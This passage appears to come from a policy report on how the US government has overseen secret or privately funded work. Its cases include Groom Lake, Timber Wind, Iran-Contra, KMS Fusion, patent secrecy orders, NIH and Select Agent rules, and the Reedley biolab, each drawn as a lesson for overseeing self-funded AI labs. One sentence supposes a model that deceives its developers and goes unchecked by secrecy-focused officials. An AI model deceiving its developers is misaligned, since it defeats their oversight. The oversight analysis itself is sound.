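Private litigants also had some success. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over wastes stored at the plant, using the same kind of citizen suit that LEAF had used in Tennessee. In 1990 a federal court held that RCRA covered the wastes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990). The next year the court ruled that the Department of Energy had broken the law by storing mixed residues without a permit, also according to the Environmental Law Reporter.

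### State secrets at Groom Lake

The same kind of lawsuit against the Air Force failed. In 1994 former workers at a secret site near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, sued over hazardous waste that they said the Air Force had burned there. Robert Frost, a sheet metal worker at the site, had died in 1990 of a liver disease associated with exposure to chemical smoke, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. His widow, Helen Frost, sued the Air Force, and Stella Kasza, the widow of another worker, sued the EPA for failing to inspect the site.

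The Air Force responded to Frost by invoking the state-secrets privilege, which also complicated the A-12 litigation. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If there is, the privilege is absolute, however much the plaintiff needs the evidence.

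The Secretary of the Air Force, Sheila Widnall, claimed the privilege for ten categories of information, including program names, budgets and "security sensitive environmental data". She relied partly on the mosaic theory, which holds that harmless facts can reveal a secret when someone combines enough of them. A list of the chemicals in a waste pit, for example, might hint at the materials in an aircraft. Judges read her classified explanation in private, and Frost's lawyers could not see it.

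The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the state secrets claim in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). Courts normally remove the secret evidence from a case and see whether the plaintiff can win with what is left. The judges thought this was impossible for Frost because the subject of her case was itself a state secret, so they dismissed the lawsuit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

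The Air Force prepared its argument much more carefully than the Department of Energy had in the Y-12 case. Judge Taylor had refused to weigh national security because the department had offered no evidence and sought no exemption. Widnall followed the required procedure, and the judges deferred to her.

Kasza did better against the EPA, although she lost that case too. After she sued, EPA staff inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995, and the Air Force gave them an inventory of its waste. Nevada officials with the right clearances saw the inspection report. The EPA and the Air Force also signed an agreement about future inspections. The courts dismissed Kasza's demand for an inspection because one had already taken place, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that her lawsuit had prompted it.

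The public never saw the results. The trial judge ruled that RCRA required the EPA to publish them unless the President granted an exemption, so in September 1995 President Clinton exempted the site from any waste rule that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people. The site still had to follow the other rules. The EPA gained knowledge and some means of verification, but the workers couldn't use any of it to find out what had been in the smoke.

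One of the appeals judges, A. Wallace Tashima, agreed that Frost should lose but thought his colleagues had given the state-secrets privilege too much scope. A presidential exemption from RCRA lasts a year, and each January the President has to tell Congress which exemptions he has granted. A department head who claims the privilege need not renew the claim or report it to anyone. Tashima argued that Congress had made one elected official, the President, responsible for these decisions, and that the majority had let any department head make them instead.

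Legal experts disagreed in 1995 about how much damage the secrecy claim would do. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Lawsuits Allege Environmental Crimes at Secret Air Base*, Robert Percival of the University of Maryland said he didn't expect the government to use the claim often in environmental cases. Stephen Dycus of Vermont Law School thought it might make it harder for people to sue over waste in some cases.

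A self-funded lab could not do what the Air Force did, because the privilege belongs to the government and a private party can neither claim nor waive it. A company such as Safe Superintelligence could ask a judge to keep its trade secrets out of the public record, but it could not end a lawsuit by declaring the whole subject secret. Similarly, under RCRA, the EPA can leave trade secrets out of the reports it publishes, but its inspectors can still see them.

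### The Timber Wind leak

An anonymous leak, not a court or a regulator, exposed Timber Wind, a Pentagon plan for a nuclear-powered rocket engine for missile defence. In 1991 someone mailed documents about it to Steven Aftergood, according to FCW's *A career as a secrecy watchdog* (2006). Aftergood was studying reactor safety at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit in Washington. The Pentagon had spent $139 million on the rocket since 1987. Timber Wind was an unacknowledged special access program, which means officials could refuse to confirm that it existed.

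The New York Times ran a front-page story about the rocket on 3 April 1991. Whoever sent the documents had no authority to release them, and FAS was not a neutral auditor. Time's *Star Wars Does It Again* reported that FAS had published them expressly to kill the project.

Congress had some information about Timber Wind before the leak. A defence law for 1988 and 1989 required the Secretary of Defense to report all special access programs to Congress (Congressional Research Service, 1989). But according to *Nuclear Rocket Redux*, a bulletin from the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon gave Congress only partial, selective briefings on Timber Wind. Even so, the Senate had proposed a substantial increase in the program's budget.

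Aftergood read the documents, interviewed officials and became convinced that the Pentagon was keeping the rocket secret mainly to avoid public controversy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, who confirmed in 1992 that officials had wrongly made Timber Wind an unacknowledged special access program, according to FAS (2009). FCW adds that the excessive secrecy had limited debate about missile defence technology.

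The effect of the leak is easy to exaggerate. Work on the rocket continued openly under the Air Force until January 1994, although the Federation of American Scientists later wrote that the front-page story soon led the government to declassify the program and then end it. In *POW/MIA Secrecy*, the Federation also reported traces of another unacknowledged rocket program, Lofty Thunder, which the Air Force had set up as a second successor to Timber Wind. The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny it.

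The Pentagon changed its procedures for approving and ending special access programs, and FCW credits Aftergood's investigation, but he probably sped up a change that was already under way. Congress had been complaining about such programs since the mid-1980s, and GAO's *Oversight of Special Access Programs Has Increased* describes a trend towards tighter control that the agency's auditors had already noticed in 1989, two years before the leak.

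Oversight of Timber Wind depended on both an outsider to raise the complaint and an insider to check it. Aftergood had some of the documents but couldn't demand the rest. The inspector general could, because his office was part of the department that ran the program. An employee of a self-funded lab could send documents to a newspaper just as easily, but no inspector general would have the job of checking whether the story was true.

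### Iran-Contra and the money from elsewhere

In all four of these cases Congress had at least voted the money. In the Iran-Contra affair, Reagan administration officials sought other money because Congress had refused to fund the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. From October 1984 the Boland Amendment, a condition Congress attached to spending laws, barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency involved in intelligence from paying for the contras' war.

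Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the President, turned to a group of private companies that became known as the Enterprise. Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, ran it with the businessman Albert Hakim. The congressional committees that investigated the affair reported in 1987 that the Enterprise had its own aircraft, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts, and had taken in about $48 million. The money came from donors, arms sales to the contras and the profit on American missiles sold secretly to Iran. North testified that William Casey, the director of the CIA, had wanted a permanent, self-financing organisation of this kind.

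Congress's control over appropriations gave it very little information about North's operation to help the contras, because the operation used no appropriated money. Newspapers reported in 1985 that North was helping them, and members of the House asked the White House about it. Officials denied it then, North denied it again the next year, and Congress had no budget records that contradicted them.

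Luck and the foreign press exposed the operation. On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the supply planes and captured an American crew member, Eugene Hasenfus. A month later a Lebanese magazine, Ash-Shiraa, revealed the arms sales to Iran. Justice Department lawyers then found a memo in North's files about using money from those sales for the contras. Congress held hearings, and an independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, brought prosecutions. But appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and his superior, John Poindexter, because the testimony they gave Congress under immunity might have influenced their trials.

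In August 1991 Congress rewrote the law on covert action as part of that year's intelligence authorisation act. President George H. W. Bush had vetoed an earlier version, partly because of how it treated requests to foreign governments and private citizens for help. Under the new law, the President must approve each covert action in writing and cannot do so retroactively. The President must also report it to the congressional intelligence committees and state whether anyone outside the government will help fund it or play a significant part. An agency may not spend money from any source on a covert action that the President has not approved.

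This responded directly to the Enterprise. Congress attached the duty to the activity, so officials could no longer avoid the duty by finding another source of money. A legislator worried about self-funded AI labs might want to do the same.

But the comparison is limited, because officials with legal duties directed the Enterprise and used it to carry out government policy. They could be prosecuted for lying to Congress about their official conduct, and the missiles sold to Iran had come from government stocks. The 1991 law binds the President and his agencies, but it does not apply to a private company that does research for its own investors, however secretive.

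### What the sponsor supplied and what others did

The sponsor did have routine access that nobody else matched, such as the monthly cost reports on the A-12. Outsiders usually arrived late and saw only part of what was going on. The mercury losses that the Department of Energy admitted at Y-12 had ended in 1977, seven years before LEAF won its case, and when the FBI raided Rocky Flats, the plant had been processing plutonium since 1952.

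But access does little good when the people who have it would rather not know. A sponsor has reason not to want to know, because it shares the blame if its program goes wrong. The Department of Energy was responsible for producing weapons at Rocky Flats and for keeping that production safe, and the jurors thought it had ignored problems. A private lab's managers have similar motives, but a government sponsor can also classify embarrassing records, claim the state-secrets privilege or ask the President for an exemption.

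Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, went further. In the federation's *Unraveling the Triple Helix of Government Secrecy* (1993), he argued that the executive branch used secrecy to gain power over Congress, hiding projects from all but a handful of members until it was too late to stop them. This is too sweeping, since the government cancelled both the A-12 and the Timber Wind nuclear rocket before either had flown. But the Timber Wind audit supports the more modest claim that officials sometimes use secrecy to avoid an argument.

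The sponsor supplied most of the continuous oversight of secret programs, but several of the most important corrections came from general statutes, criminal investigators, leaks and the press. A self-funded lab escapes the sponsor's continuous oversight, but it also has no government customer to help it hide things, so it should be easier to sue or search than the Air Force.

Some of the outsiders' legal rights didn't depend on public money. LEAF could have brought its lawsuit against a private factory, and the FBI could have obtained a warrant to search one. The inspector general, by contrast, could audit Timber Wind only because the rocket was a Pentagon program.

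Outsiders also need evidence, which may be harder to get from an AI lab than from a weapons plant. Y-12 discharged its waste into creeks that ran to the Clinch River, and the workers at Groom Lake breathed the smoke. A company that uses a model only on its own computers may produce nothing that a neighbour or state inspector would notice, so employees would be the most likely source of evidence. Even a detailed leak would be of limited use if the lab's conduct were legal. LEAF won because Congress had already passed a law on hazardous waste, and the FBI got its warrant because breaking that law was a crime.

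## Has the US government controlled a secret laboratory it did not pay for?

The US government controlled such a laboratory for about five years. Between late 1969 and early 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the US nuclear program, decided whether a company called KMS could work on nuclear fusion and what its scientists could publish. Private investors paid for the work.

The AEC relied on a law about nuclear information that officials read as covering anyone who produced such information. KMS is therefore the closest precedent for government control of a self-funded AI lab, although the company had ties to the government despite funding itself.

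### Brueckner, Siegel and the stop order

In 1968 the AEC sent Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, to a conference in the Soviet Union. Several foreign teams there were trying to produce fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy, by heating fuel with lasers. Brueckner's computer simulations suggested that compressing the fuel would work much better.

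In Brueckner's design, a laser hits a tiny hollow sphere filled with heavy forms of hydrogen. The surface vaporises and flies outwards, pushing the rest of the sphere inwards, and the squeezed fuel gets hot enough for some of its nuclei to fuse. He calculated that a laser pulse of about one kilojoule, roughly the energy needed to warm a cup of water by one degree, could ignite the fuel. Lasers that could deliver such a pulse seemed only a few years away.

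A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fusion fuel, using X-rays from an atomic bomb. Brueckner knew this from consulting in 1953 at Los Alamos, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. In the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), Brueckner said he hadn't been thinking of the bomb when he ran the simulations, but he accepted that what he knew about it had influenced his early designs.

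The government had also paid for the first simulations, though accounts differ on which agency. Brueckner remembered a grant from the AEC. According to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which draws on Wellerstein's research, the AEC wasn't interested and the Department of Defense paid. The catalogue entry for the American Institute of Physics' *Documents relating to the KMS Fusion Project, Inc* lists a contract with the Defense Atomic Support Agency, which supports the second account. Either way, officials had some reason to suspect that Brueckner was taking government secrets into business.

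In 1969 Brueckner took the idea to Keeve "Kip" Siegel, the founder of KMS Industries, where Brueckner was already a consultant, and Siegel agreed to back it. An AEC official advised them to apply for patents to protect their position, and Brueckner filed several applications that summer. The AEC sent them to Los Alamos and to Livermore, the other main weapons design laboratory. John Nuckolls at Livermore had been secretly working on a similar idea since 1960, so the government's experts on the KMS design were also KMS's competitors.

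According to Scienceline, officials ordered Brueckner and Siegel to suspend their work in October 1969 and later threatened Brueckner with jail. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Lasers and Laser Applications*, a bulletin issued in April 1969, already classified this type of fusion research as secret, so the commission had not made up the rule to stop them.

Siegel and his lawyers appealed to the AEC's commissioners. In February 1970 the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, let the company go ahead on condition that it treat the research as classified and keep it as secure as a national laboratory would. Brueckner later told Wellerstein that the AEC had been demanding but fair, and had delayed the company by only a few months. Wellerstein noted that letters from the time give a different impression. The letters are probably the better guide to how people felt, since Brueckner was looking back almost forty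 years, but he was right about the length of the delay if the stop order came in October.

### Information that is born secret

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The 1954 definition covers all data on three subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium;
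3. the use of that material to produce energy.

Data leaves the category only if the government declassifies it. KMS used hydrogen rather than plutonium or uranium, so the AEC's concern was that its research might help someone design a weapon.

Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that, unlike ordinary classified information, it is secret without any official's decision. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, traced the idea in a study printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). He found that the Atomic Energy Commission had always applied it to private work, even to an idea "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

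The Act doesn't say this. It refers to "all data" without mentioning who produced it. In 1947 the Attorney General, Tom Clark, told the AEC that Congress had probably meant to include private research, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove any doubt. The AEC passed his letter to Congress, which did nothing about it.

For the next decade the AEC avoided the problem by making sure every company with Restricted Data had signed a contract or an access agreement. This became harder in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. Centrifuges worried the AEC because they might let someone make bomb material in a small, easily hidden plant. The AEC's staff pointed out that a company that did not want the government's centrifuge secrets would not have to accept the government's controls. So in 1961 the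 AEC extended its access rules to private centrifuge work, whether or not the company wanted any government data.

In 1964 the AEC staff drafted a broader rule, Part 26, that would have required a permit for anyone who wanted to share privately produced Restricted Data. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Department of Justice, doubted that the AEC had the authority to issue it. He noted that the Act required clearances for the staff of contractors and licensees, and let the AEC regulate data that people received through activities the Act authorised. A company with no contract or licence fell outside both provisions. Barrett thought that controlling private research was such a drastic step that Congress would have authorised it explicitly if it had meant to allow it.

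Franklin Parks, a lawyer at the AEC, replied that Barrett was reading each provision in isolation. Congress had passed the Act when the country was desperate to protect the secret of the bomb, and Parks thought it would have been strange for Congress to leave a gap for private inventors. Parks was probably right about the mood in Congress, but Barrett had the better reading of the text. His colleagues eventually accepted a version of Part 26 that left out the criminal penalties.

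When the AEC published its draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that it violated the right to free speech. The AEC revised the draft several times without satisfying its critics, and in January 1969 the commissioners sent it back for more legal study. They never issued it. When KMS consulted the AEC later that year, the agency claimed sweeping authority over private nuclear research but had no regulation for exercising it.

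### A contract with no money in it

For KMS, the AEC returned to an older arrangement, the no-cost contract. The company agreed to follow the government's security and classification rules, and the government paid it nothing.

In 1967, AEC lawyers had considered using such contracts for all private Restricted Data but disliked the idea. They thought forcing people to sign contracts would be "very unorthodox", since a government normally issues rules and doesn't negotiate with the people it governs. They also worried that different companies would get different terms. The AEC used the contract with KMS anyway because Part 26 had failed.

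KMS accepted these terms so that it could resume the work officials had told it to stop. The Atomic Energy Act thus gave the AEC something other than money to bargain with.

It is hard to say how well this would have held up in court. Energy Department officials told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that having Restricted Data was not in itself a crime. They also thought it would be hard to require review of work by private researchers who had never had access to government secrets. The Act's criminal penalties were mainly for passing the data to others. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose article the committee reprinted, argued that officials had no power to impose clearance rules on private nuclear information even if the Act covered it.

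Siegel might therefore have won if he had ignored the stop order and let the government sue. But he would have risked a lot, especially Brueckner's freedom. Brueckner had seen real weapons secrets, so prosecutors could have accused him of disclosing those without relying on the born-classified theory. His earlier consulting for KMS had also been classified, so the company presumably had other government business to protect. The AEC would have had less leverage over a scientist who had never held a clearance and a company that had never worked for the government.

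In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a reporter, said he had used only public information. A federal judge blocked publication and rejected the argument that the Atomic Energy Act was too vague or too broad. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether it was constitutional to treat nuclear weapons information as "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it is created.

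The Justice Department took another year to announce that it would not prosecute anyone. At a hearing during that year, Representative Paul McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, a lawyer for the Energy Department, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi said that might well be true, and the threat seems to have mattered more than the law in the case of KMS as well.

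### The regulator as competitor

By May 1971 KMS seemed "content to operate" under its no-cost contract, according to a staff memo that the AEC's secretary circulated (McCool, 1971, *Laser Classification Panel*). But Moshe Lubin, who worked on laser fusion at the University of Rochester, said the secrecy rules had limited his research.

The staff thought that strict secrecy would be hard to maintain for long if laser fusion turned out to have civilian uses. An outside panel recommended gradual declassification, but the two weapons laboratories and the Department of Defense warned of the dangers. One warning is in Haussmann (1970), *Classification of Laser-Induced Thermonuclear Explosives*, a memo to a member of a group reviewing the rules. Haussmann pointed out that early experiments on pure-fusion explosives would need only a laboratory and trivial amounts of nuclear material. He thought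 that governments, which had long worried about how many countries would get the bomb, might now have to worry about how many organisations would.

In May 1972 the AEC let Nuckolls describe laser fusion at a public conference, and that September he and his colleagues published the basic method in *Nature*. Brueckner told Wellerstein that this had upset him, because secrecy rules had kept him from saying the same things in his own papers. Anyone could now read about the method, so KMS lost much of its advantage.

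Scienceline describes the release as the government's response to Siegel, who had been leaking to newspapers and complaining that officials were silencing him. That may be part of the reason, but the AEC also had its panel's advice from the year before. The AEC had a conflict of interest because it decided what KMS could publish while running the company's strongest competitor. A government office overseeing private AI labs would have the same conflict if the government were building advanced AI itself.

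### Neutrons and a paying customer

Siegel sold several of KMS Industries' divisions to raise money, and in 1971 he set up KMS Fusion in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Brueckner moved there to run the research, with about 40 scientists. On 1 May 1974 they fired their laser at a fuel sphere and detected neutrons, the particles that fusion gives off. Siegel announced the result at the company's annual shareholders' meeting on 13 May.

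KMS Fusion produced the first laser-fusion neutrons in the United States, and private investors had paid for all of its work until then. Elmer Staats, the head of the GAO, confirmed both points in *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser Fusion Program* (1978).

However, the KMS shots produced only about 10,000 to 300,000 neutrons, orders of magnitude fewer than the company had calculated. Brueckner later said that he had underestimated the laser energy needed for ignition by a factor of a thousand. At the AEC's request, Livermore scientists had already tested his design with their own secret computer program and predicted about a thousandth of the output KMS expected. The experimental results were close to Livermore's prediction.

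KMS didn't know about Livermore's secret test. The test helped the AEC by showing that the company's most important claim was badly wrong, but KMS's investors had no way to learn this.

Brueckner went back to his university in the autumn of 1974, and Siegel, who was running out of money, asked the government for support. The company's first government contract for fusion research, worth $350,000, began in February 1975. In March, Siegel had a stroke while testifying to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and he died soon afterwards. A much larger contract followed in June, and by February 1978 KMS Fusion had received about $22 million in federal money.

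The government's checks changed once it was paying KMS. Staats compared the company's work with its contract requirements. KMS had done well at making fuel spheres, but under its 1976 contract the laser had fallen well short of the promised power. The company had relied on calculations that were too simple, and later ones showed the laser could reach only about 25% of the original figure. Dirt on the optical equipment had reduced the power further. After KMS cleaned up the laser with help from Livermore's staff, its average power nearly doubled.

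The no-cost contract had not made anyone in the government responsible for finding dirty lenses. If the laser didn't work, Siegel's investors would lose their money, but the secrets would still be safe.

Federal funding also gave the government a much simpler way to end the work. In January 1990 an expert panel recommended ending KMS's part of the national program, according to GAO (1990). The company lost its federal funding that year and closed as a fusion laboratory. Twenty years earlier, a stop order backed by the threat of jail had delayed the company's work for about four months.

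### Uranium enrichment and the duty to report

The US government has classified private research other than KMS's. In 2001, officials used the Atomic Energy Act to classify SILEX, an Australian company's process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Federation of American Scientists described this as the only case in which the government had classified privately produced information, but soon had to correct itself. A former head of classification at the Department of Energy remembered that officials had also classified some of KMS's technology, and his successor, Andrew Weston-Dawkes, recalled another private process that used lasers to separate isotopes.

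Weston-Dawkes said the government had a long history of approaching people in the private sector about work that might need classifying. He cited a 1972 public notice in which the AEC instructed anyone working on isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment, to tell the agency as soon as they had demonstrated a method. The AEC would then advise them on classification and reporting.

The Atomic Energy Act also imposes a wider reporting duty. Anyone who makes an invention useful for producing special nuclear material or using atomic energy must either apply for a patent or send the government a full description within six months. The government can learn of the invention either way, because the Patent Office has to let the Department of Energy see the patent application.

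These duties depend on what someone has discovered, regardless of who paid or whether there is a product. Congress could similarly require an AI lab to report when one of its models can do something specified in the law, even if the lab never releases the model. The weakness of such a rule is that the government mostly has to trust people to report themselves. The 1972 notice would have reached a conscientious researcher, but someone who kept quiet might have gone unnoticed for years.

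### Secrets protected, safety unchecked

The AEC's power over KMS shows that a law about a subject can give the government control over research without a contract, at least if the company isn't willing to fight. Under the law, officials learned about the research from the patent applications and had the authority to suspend it. According to Brueckner, a large group from Livermore came to review the results after the first neutrons, so the government could also verify the company's work to some extent.

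But the AEC used all this mainly to stop information from spreading. This had some safety value, because Haussmann worried that other people would learn how to build a weapon. A security regime for AI labs could be useful in the same way, by making it harder for a foreign government or criminal group to steal a powerful model.

Secrecy rules would do little about dangers inside the lab. Officials who enforce them want to know who has access to a model and whether the computers are secure. They have no particular reason to ask whether the model deceives its developers or what the lab is using it for. SSI would already meet the main requirement of the Restricted Data rules, which is not to disclose the information.

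Other parts of the Atomic Energy Act do deal with safety. Private companies need licences for reactors and many radioactive materials, and inspectors can check on the companies regardless of who is paying. These provisions are a better model than the secrecy rules for overseeing a self-funded lab, although they work partly because officials can count and track nuclear material.

After KMS Fusion closed, its building stood abandoned for almost two years with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, still inside. Pipes froze and burst, and the flooding spread contamination. The Department of Energy and Livermore eventually cleaned it up. The company had been a government contractor for fifteen years, so government sponsorship hadn't prevented the problem either.

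### Cryptography without a born-secret law

Cryptography, the science of codes, was also vital to national security in the 1970s, but Congress had never made new work in the field automatically secret. President Carter's 1978 executive order generally barred officials from classifying private research that didn't draw on government secrets, unless the government acquired ownership of the result. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, therefore had much less power over private cryptographers than the AEC had over KMS.

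The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 did give the government one power. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosing an invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to reveal the invention and holds up the patent. The order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it.

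In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. His university protested, and the government lifted the order within about two months. The House Committee on Government Operations blamed "bureaucratic mischance," because the NSA had let a subordinate make a decision that the law gave to its director.

The committee thought the system treated private inventors badly. About 3,500 secrecy orders were in force in 1980. The Patent Office couldn't refuse an agency's request for an order, agencies didn't have to explain their requests to anyone higher up, and no court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors could ask for compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested. Some of those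 claims went to court.

KMS was subject to this system too. The government put a secrecy order on Brueckner's patent application for his fuel spheres in October 1970 and lifted it four years later. A patent examiner then rejected the application, saying the invention was useful only in an atomic weapon. Brueckner appealed, with support from the Department of Energy, and won in 1980. He got the patent in 1981, seven years after he left the company.

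A secrecy order couldn't stop a cryptographer who published without applying for a patent. The NSA wanted to see such papers first, and in February 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, proposed a compromise in which researchers would voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication and the agency could ask them to change or withhold a paper. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary.

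The proposal built on an existing practice. The year before, the House committee had noted that authors often sent papers to the NSA for comment, and had warned that the agency might lose their goodwill if it objected too freely. The NSA would have to rely entirely on that goodwill, because the scheme set no penalty for authors who ignored its advice.

AI research is legally much closer to cryptography in 1978 than to laser fusion. Apart from export controls, which can limit what a lab sends abroad, no general law makes a discovery about AI secret because of its subject. The NSA's methods also depended on researchers wanting to patent or publish their work. A lab that keeps its inventions as trade secrets and publishes no papers would have nothing to send to the Patent Office or the NSA.

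## What happens when safety rules follow public money and a private laboratory takes none?

American biologists who modify genes follow safety rules mostly because the government funds their institutions. A company that takes no public money can legally ignore many of those rules, unless it handles a pathogen on a government list. We can therefore use biology to compare, fairly directly, rules that depend on funding with rules that depend on having something dangerous.

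### How one grant covers a whole institution

In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different sources. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, the following February to discuss the risks. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the work.

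The NIH Guidelines are a condition of funding. An institution that receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, whoever pays for it. If a university has one such grant, a professor there whose recombinant DNA research is funded entirely by a drug company must follow them too. The drug company's own scientists don't have to, unless the company also takes NIH money for this research.

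Each institution must set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom must represent the local community and have no other connection to the institution. The committee decides how securely researchers must contain an experiment, and they can't start the riskier kinds until it approves. Members may not review projects in which they have a financial interest. The institution must report serious accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and must give the public the committee's minutes on request.

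If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for recombinant DNA research, or require it to get NIH's approval before each project. A large university would take either threat seriously, but a laboratory that takes no NIH money has no such funding to lose.

### Why the rules never reached industry

Officials noticed this gap almost immediately. In 1977 an interagency committee recommended a law covering all recombinant DNA research, and members of Congress introduced several bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted the federal health department to do it.

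Many scientists lobbied against the bills because they feared that Congress would write strict rules into law, and that the rules would remain in force even if the danger turned out to be small. Their case grew stronger in June 1977, when experts at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most of the experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September, and neither the House nor the Senate passed any of the others.

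The scientists were largely right about the risks, since decades of recombinant DNA research haven't caused the epidemics people feared. But Congress had refused to give officials general power over private laboratories because one technique looked safer than expected, and officials still lacked that power when more dangerous techniques appeared. Some cities did act, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied to all recombinant DNA research there, even by companies.

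NIH settled for inviting companies to comply voluntarily. The current Guidelines still encourage this and include provisions that make it easier. A company can mark what it sends as a trade secret. It can also lend NIH its records, ask whether the public could obtain them, and take them back if so. NIH also relaxes its conflict-of-interest rule so that a company's employees can help approve a project in which they have a financial stake, provided they don't work on it.

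Some companies cooperated. Around 1979 Eli Lilly and Genentech asked NIH to approve their plans to grow modified bacteria in large volumes. Both companies wanted to sell medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have to approve, so they had good reason to stay on good terms with federal health officials. A company that told NIH nothing faced no penalty. NIH could not count such companies, so nobody could say what share of the industry complied.

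### What the Select Agent rules add

Congress was stricter about the most dangerous pathogens. In 1995 a microbiologist named Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by mail order, and prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because possessing the bacteria wasn't a crime. The next year Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. After someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession.

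The resulting Select Agent rules cover dozens of listed pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, plague and Ebola. They apply to anyone in the United States who has one, regardless of funding, with some exemptions, such as for small amounts of some toxins.

A laboratory that wants a listed pathogen must first register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. It has to tell officials which pathogens it will hold, which rooms it will use, what work it will do and who will have access. The FBI checks the backgrounds of those people and of a private company's owners. The laboratory also needs written plans for safety, security and emergencies. Officials may inspect the building before they approve the registration, and a supplier can't send the pathogen until they have authorised that particular transfer.

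After that, the laboratory has to keep records of its stocks and of everyone who enters, and report any theft, loss or release immediately. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy its records. A few experiments need separate approval, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Officials can suspend or revoke a registration, and anyone who knowingly keeps a listed pathogen without one can go to prison for up to five years.

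Like the Atomic Energy Act, these rules apply whoever funds the work, so officials can learn what a laboratory is doing, verify it and intervene without a contract or a grant. The conditions are similar to those of a facility clearance, but a defence contractor can end its inspections by giving up government business. A registered laboratory would have to give up the pathogen.

The federal select agent rules don't cover dangerous pathogens that aren't on the select agent list. Inspectors visit laboratories that have registered, so they may not notice someone who has never contacted the CDC.

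### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose sticking out of a hole in the wall of a warehouse that had supposedly been empty for more than a decade. Inside she found people in lab coats, medical freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice, according to *Investigation into the Reedley Biolab*, a November 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

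Jiabei "Jesse" Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada, ran the laboratory under a false name. His companies sold fraudulent medical test kits. The committee also traced more than $1.3 million in payments from Chinese banks that it couldn't explain.

The labels on the vials listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis, hepatitis, dengue and a deadly form of malaria. Many other vials had no label, or one in a code that investigators never fully deciphered. A worker told officials that the mice had been genetically engineered to catch and carry the virus that causes COVID-19. American laboratories had supplied many of the pathogens. Federal rules did not even require buyers of pathogens to show identification, except for Select Agents.

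#### Who acted and who didn't

Harper referred the case to the FBI. About two months later, according to local officials, agents told her they had closed their investigation because they believed the property held no weapons of mass destruction.

The city then obtained an inspection warrant and searched the warehouse on 16 March 2023. Local officials spent months asking the CDC for help. They told the committee that CDC staff had refused to speak to them and sometimes hung up mid-conversation. The CDC sent a team at the start of May, after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened.

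The CDC team read the labels but tested nothing, even after local officials offered to pay for the tests. In an email, CDC staff explained that most of what they could identify was not a Select Agent and so fell outside their authority. They didn't know what was in the unlabelled vials, but the CDC still reported that it had found no evidence of Select Agents. The House Select Committee on the CCP found no law that stopped the CDC from testing the vials. It also found evidence that Zhu's companies had imported infectious material without a permit. That is illegal regardless of who pays for the research, and the CDC is responsible for enforcing that rule.

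According to Newsweek, the CDC said it "strongly disputes" the criticism, and the account of the phone calls comes from the local officials. But the email supports the committee's main complaint that the CDC took a narrow view of its job.

The city dealt with most of the danger under ordinary laws. Its officials had found building code breaches, and the companies had been disposing of dead mice without a licensed medical waste haulier. A court let the city clear the site as a public nuisance. During the clearance that July, workers reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola" with sealed silver bags inside. The committee concluded that no one would ever know which pathogens Zhu had kept.

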